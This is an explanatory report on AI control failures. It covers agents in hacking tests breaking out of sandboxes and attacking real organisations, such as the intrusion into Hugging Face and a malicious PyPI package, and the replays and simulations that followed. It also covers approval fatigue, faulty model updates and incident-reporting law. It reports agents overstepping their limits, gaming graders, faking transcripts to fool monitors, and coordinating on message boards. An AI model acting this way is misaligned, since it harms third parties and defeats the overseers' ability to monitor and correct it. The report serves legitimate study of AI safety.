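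The trial ran the models without their safety classifiers, though presumably with their refusal training. It therefore comes close to measuring what a novice gains when someone has completely bypassed the classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

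So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

Other evidence is less reassuring. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the difference between this result and the more reassuring ones. But the institute also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed.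 Hong and colleagues checked for this link only in the cell-growing task and found none.

The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Its participants struggled partly because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and better models could make fewer such mistakes. Practical skill may improve more slowly, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic says its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

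The trial also tested only beginners. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some with access to laboratories and virus samples. They already had much of the practical skill that the beginners lacked, and they were better able to notice when a model was wrong. Bypassing the safeguards could help them considerably more, but no comparable trial has measured how much.

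## AI agents that break out of their limits

An agent can also get past a control on its own while working on a task that nobody meant to be harmful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations or people during hacking exercises that called only for attacks on practice targets. The testers had turned off guard classifiers and other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the models were research prototypes, and none was doing ordinary work for a customer, but these cases are the fullest record so far of what capable agents do when a restriction gets in the way of a goal.

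### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during the ExploitGym hacking test. In this test, an agent has to write a working attack on a given software flaw and prove its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. The main control was to isolate each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents fetched any software they needed from a package server inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran without the hacking classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that the company uses in its public products.

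Isolation had started to fail in training runs two months earlier. On May 8, an agent needed web pages for a spreadsheet task but could not open them, so it tried to reach them through the package server and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and began using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, which was forbidden. An internal OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access around that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

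On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server. A security monitor raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the alarm to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and to get into the network, but advised that the run could continue. The control therefore failed at a human decision rather than at detection. Agents kept using the server heavily until it crashed on July 4.

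While restoring the server, OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken it over. The company rebuilt it, removed the password that all the agents had shared and blocked the flaw they had exploited. Security tests resumed on July 7 with every sandbox still dependent on the same server, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again by another route.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its users' datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, took private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single worker to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used a stranger's account on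 another company's service to store what they collected. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitor flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff stopped the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, the attack had been over for a week, and eight weeks had passed since the internal team first saw agents on the internet.

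### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company and worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

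About 95% of the agents ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Most of the evidence therefore concerns a prototype that only a few staff used. However, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face worker, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target. They expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way, so they did not simply submit the flags. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the grader, and the attack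 on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

The agents were trying to fool a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy. METR also found agents doing this, but in a sample of 100 that joined at the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly looking for information about the grader and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts.

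The agents' chains of thought show little sign that they misunderstood what the task allowed. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these very rarely changed what they did. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began soon took part in it.

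The message board seems to have made the problem much worse. Agents assigned work to one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR notes that the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings. So one agent's discovery could redirect hundreds of others within hours.

Some agents also found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contain such fakes. All the fakes that METR found were small trials, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic grader, not OpenAI's staff. But a monitor that relies on the same transcripts could miss what an agent actually did.

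OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, agreed with the researchers on seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how staff responded. The researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the percentages for motives, which the researchers had no time to check closely.

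### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 past test runs. It found three incidents, which it announced on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth turned up in August among transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

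In all four incidents, a model had to find a flag on a practice target built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Isolation from the internet was again the main control, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so the agents did not have to defeat it. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access and was in a simulation, and did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

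In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read that employees of a fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and wait for the practice target to install it. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers Claude tried required a phone number. Claude tried and failed to find money to pay for one, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

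The package was public for less than an hour before PyPI removed it, and in that time 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely open new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the package, and Claude used them to get into that company's live database. Claude was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time.

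The other three models caused harm by more direct routes:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs, it attacked that company and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of its data. In at least one run, it also deleted a user's account.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It went looking for another, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into an unrelated company's application.
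- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable in January 2026 and tried to abandon the task. Its stop command did not work because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times, then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

Nobody noticed the incidents while they were happening, although the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests live could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner.

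The three incidents in the first search involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate covers all the runs, so it doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves once isolation fails. The rate could be far higher among runs that had an open connection and a target that the model could not reach or defeat, but Anthropic has not said how many such runs there were.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

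In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. It had told Claude that the internet was out of reach, so Claude assumed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company.

By September, Anthropic had concluded in a new assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

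The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that PyPI was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1% during the run.

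Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the systems were real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It continued to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, regardless of the added evidence. It gave up the planned upload only when a message explicitly said that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

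A reminder to stay within the named targets became less effective as Mythos 5 continued working. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three more of its own steps followed. Refusals weaken similarly in long conversations, though there the pressure comes from a persistent user instead of the model's own recent work.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

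It now seems more likely that the research model stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the model had a command that let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. Together with the Opus 4.6 version's eight attempts to abandon its task, this suggests that giving a model a working way to quit is an easy and useful control.

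Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it thinks leaving out one type of exercise likely contributed. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released another version without this training, partly because it suspected that the exercises made the model lazy and staff found the released version more usable. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

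These experiments are limited because the replays began partway through runs that had already gone wrong, other AI models did much of the scoring, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The revised explanation is still more convincing than the first, partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

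### Testing whether it would happen again

Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, using a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. It counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in ordinary technical work |
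|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 did unusually badly, so comparing the new models only with it exaggerates the progress. The improvement is clearer in the other scenario, which involved general programming, data and infrastructure tasks that a model could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

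An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the percentages, so they don't estimate how often models would behave this way in the real world. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. A model that attacks a system it has correctly identified as simulated may leave real ones alone. But Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that the real internet was fake, so a model's statement that its surroundings are fake is weak protection for real systems.

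Anthropic also ran a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack (earn high scores by unintended means) did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind its own research model, so shortcuts rewarded in training may well have contributed to the real attack.

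### The UK institute's tests

Five days after Anthropic's first announcement, the AI Security Institute reported a case of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

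That is 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to escape its sandbox.

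The institute acknowledges that it is partly to blame. It had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, and a faulty prompt in some runs implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise legitimately.

### Which of the models were products

| Incident | Model | Available to customers? |
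|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI research model, about 95% of agents | No, and never intended for release |
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of agents | Yes |
| Malicious package | Claude Mythos 5 | Yes |
| Company with a similar name | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes |
| Lost target | Anthropic research model | No |
| Failed stop command | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Only in a later version |
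| UK exercise | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan a general release of its research model. The largest attack therefore came mainly from a prototype. Most of the other cases came from products or from models that later became products. Customers normally get those products with classifiers turned on, but the classifiers were off in the tests.

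On July 19, agents running on another prototype, a different OpenAI research model, used keys left behind by the earlier agents to take control of part of OpenAI's own network. This model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but its later training was different.

### How much to blame the test conditions

Much of the criticism concerned the testers. Shepparton News took the UK case as a sign of lax safeguards around agent testing. Willison (2026) introduced the case with "It happened again" and stressed that the safety filters were off. On this view, the testers told models to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and left a way out, so the damage would be better evidence of careless testing than of flaws in the systems that customers use.

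OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real website during an exercise at Irregular, after the same kind of configuration error and another coincidence of names. Since models from rival developers went wrong in the same way in one tester's environment, the environment is a likely cause. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on how tests with internet access should run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

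Experiments after the incidents suggest that ordinary safeguards would have helped. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding the instructions and software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic found that several of its existing safeguards would have blocked most or all of the incidents it tested.

Developers use several controls because they expect some to fail. Testers who turn off the classifiers rely on isolation, and if that also fails, only the model's own training is left. Anthropic accepts this reasoning: "Ultimately, Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." In these incidents, Claude mostly did not behave appropriately. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, and Mythos 5 did so after strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

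Some of the agents had been told their limits. ExploitGym's instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they put enormous effort into getting round that rule. The instructions in the UK exercise named the networks that the agents could attack. Better instructions would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but the effect of the reminder in the Mythos 5 replays faded, so instructions alone may not be enough in a run that lasts a day or more. A rule given at the start may hold better than one added after the model has gone off course, but Anthropic did not test this.

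The criticism of the environments also fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had no barrier to get past, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in theirs and found more after the company repaired it. OpenAI's barrier did have design weaknesses, such as one server shared by all the agents, but many companies protect their networks in a similar way.

The critics are probably right that the incidents exaggerate the danger from a typical product with all its safeguards on. The UK institute saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But the conditions that provoked the behaviour in hacking tests also occur in businesses, where agents are given tasks that turn out to be impossible, permissions are unclear and networks are badly configured. In Anthropic's simulations, several released models tried to leave the sandbox during routine technical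 work. Anthropic says it does not know how often customers' agents meet such conditions, and without that figure nobody can estimate the real rate from the simulated ones.

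## Controls that operators switch off, misconfigure or stop maintaining

Anthropic's hacking incidents happened partly because people had left an internet connection open by mistake. When an operator makes a similar mistake with a public product, a control can stop protecting millions of users overnight. Other controls lapse more slowly and partly by choice, as when users stop reading the requests they approve or a company decides that a safeguard takes too much time.

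### Two faulty updates

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear.

The fault came from reinforcement learning. The reward for each answer combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

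VentureBeat (2025) reported that users found ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The update did well on general tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, perhaps because it agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's published rules for its models.

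By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days from the start of the rollout. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

Elon Musk's company xAI had a shorter failure in July 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on X. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally restored old instructions. These described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and be engaging. When the post was extremist,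 Grok's reply tended to be extremist too.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok also posted antisemitic stereotypes and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with Jewish people. Other users got it to write violent rape stories. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

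NPR pointed to another likely cause. The previous weekend, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it deleted that line on July 8. Both explanations could be right, and both involve only a few lines of text. Two months earlier, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions for false claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Instructions are much easier to both repair and break than a model's weights because they are easier to change.

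### When approval becomes routine

Human approval only works as a control if people check what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of requests, and so does a careless user who refuses 30 at random, but the careless user stops only about one of the dangerous requests. Researchers can tell these users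 apart only if they know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval request. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and people working on real projects may be more careful, but they would have to refuse several times as often for approval to be a dependable control.

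In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

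Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour the third, because they would expect reviewers with well-founded trust to keep inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

That argument is suggestive but not decisive. Comments often point out problems, so better code would also attract fewer of them, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. Approval rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, which makes it less likely that better agents explain the whole change. But the study didn't measure code quality directly, so it can't distinguish earned trust from inattention.

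Experienced users may also supervise agents differently. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is still oversight, but it may come too late if the agent has done something irreversible.

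Some evidence links poor user review to actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, which some users do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt did not give users enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

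Collections of damage reports leave out the sessions where approval worked, so these numbers don't show how often it fails. They do suggest that asking users to pay closer attention would solve only part of the problem. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns more generally that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it properly.

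### Safeguards that companies relax

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by removing most approval prompts. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

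The company's main reason was that the classifier did better than people. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users had chosen their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also had commercial reasons, since agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer. Business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions.

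The change goes against advice that Kasneci and Kasneci had published a month earlier, which was to automate only low-risk actions, require a person's explicit confirmation for medium-risk ones and add independent verification for high-risk ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that when a user refuses a request because they object to the agent's goal, the agent may look for another way to reach it. One interviewee had refused several requests and could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit. Auto mode could have the same weakness, because an agent that the classifier blocks usually tries another way without asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking.

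Anthropic has good evidence that the old control worked badly, but its experiment compared the classifier with frequent prompts about single commands, not with fewer, clearer prompts. When Claude asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, so they do push back on some kinds of request, though perhaps often for reasons other than safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could undo an action and saving the strongest warnings for actions they could not undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

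xAI's treatment of Grok is harder to defend. It removed the permission to make politically incorrect claims after the antisemitic posts, but The Decoder found a similar permission in the instructions for Grok 4, the next version. xAI could argue that its investigation had blamed other lines. Musk had also complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and wanted it to be less deferential to the press.

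The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had already called the July update to the instructions "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, had told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their instructions. If so, requiring claims to be well supported is a weak limit, because the model must itself judge the support.

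Anthropic's safeguard was a default setting and xAI's was a line of instructions. Neither was a formal safety policy, so each company could change its safeguard as an ordinary product decision.

### Systems that nobody looks after

Some controls lapse because people stop maintaining them, but there is little evidence on this. One of the better measurements comes from US veterans' hospitals, whose risk formula stayed the same after its release in January 2019 while its flags became less reliable. For newer AI systems, most of the evidence is counts of what is still running.

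Ollama is a program for running open-weight models on a user's own computer. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running it in 130 countries. These computers operated outside the safeguards and monitoring that commercial platforms provide by default. Nearly half had tool-calling features that let a model run code or connect to other systems.

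Many of these computers may have been online only briefly, because a core of 23,000 accounted for most of the activity over 293 days of scanning. Owners of privately run models may also update them and add safeguards. The count is therefore better evidence of how many systems lack a provider's protection than of how many have been abandoned.

Companies can also forget about their own agents, which may keep working passwords and broad access after the employees responsible for them have left. Particle News reports that the security vendor Token Security found that about two thirds of agentic chatbots went unused after they were created but still had access. This second-hand figure comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, and it measures a risk rather than actual harm.

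There is even less evidence about the products of failed AI companies. In principle, a customer could be left running a model with nobody to patch its software, retrain its filters or respond to reports of danger. It is unclear how often this happens or whether it has hurt anyone.

### Who must monitor systems and report failures

The EU's AI Act places these duties mainly on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name. A provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, credit assessment or a medical device, must monitor the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to national authorities. Businesses that use these systems must also monitor them.

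A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on reporting, lists them as:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights
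- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The limit is 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for serious infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach of people's rights. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the text of the law reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

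Most of this has little practical effect yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as National Law Review explains. The current dates are:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the Act, including its chapter on monitoring and incident reports |
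| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the chapter that requires monitoring and reports. That chapter has formally applied since August 2026. However, its main duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are not yet in force. Providers therefore probably have little to report under it before December 2027.

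The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delaying the rules mostly postponed the problem, because the law requires too much of high-risk systems and its demands will be no more reasonable later.

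Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, the law firm Freshfields notes. The amendment also makes that office responsible for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Union's official text. The office will therefore often supervise both a chatbot and the model behind it.

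California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. They require large AI companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and taken private data, but the immediate damage was far below those thresholds, so the company had no legal duty to disclose the attack.

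Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, told Booth the reporting threshold was so high that companies would report "only the most grievous incidents". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version New York's legislature passed would have required disclosure. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed.

California's definition is somewhat wider than Booth's summary. SB 53 also covers a loss of control over a model that causes any death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These clauses probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because it injured nobody and the agents' faked transcripts were trials aimed at an automatic grader.

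A high reporting threshold spares companies and officials from handling many minor reports, but it also excludes the failures that could give the earliest warning. The GPT-4o and Grok updates would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold too. Booth also notes that no law governs the security of models used only inside a company.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that one system seldom works well both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. US aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system that can keep the people who use it anonymous. A similar reporting system for AI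 could collect reports of near misses and smaller failures without lowering the thresholds for mandatory reports.

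## How a failed control leads to harm, and how control is restored

Most control failures cause no harm. A filter can be down for an hour when no one asks for anything dangerous, or a safeguard can miss a request that the model isn't capable of carrying out. Engineers who design emergency systems for industrial plants have long accounted for this. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university course slides on reliability by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank with an emergency valve that closes if the tank overfills. A stuck valve does no damage until there is a demand, which is an event the valve is meant to handle.

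### From a failed control to harm

For a single request or task given to an AI system, the probability of harm is a product of five terms:

P(harm) = P(D) × P(F | D) × P(O | D, F) × P(C | D, F, O) × P(N | D, F, O, C)

The bar means "given", so each term assumes that everything listed after the bar has already happened.

- P(D) is the chance that the request makes a dangerous demand, whether from an attacker, an ordinary user or the agent's own plan.
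- P(F | D) is the chance that the control in question fails to stop it, because the control is absent or misses it.
- P(O | D, F) is the chance that all the other layers miss it too.
- P(C | D, F, O) is the chance that the system is capable of doing the harm.
- P(N | D, F, O, C) is the chance that nobody stops it in time.

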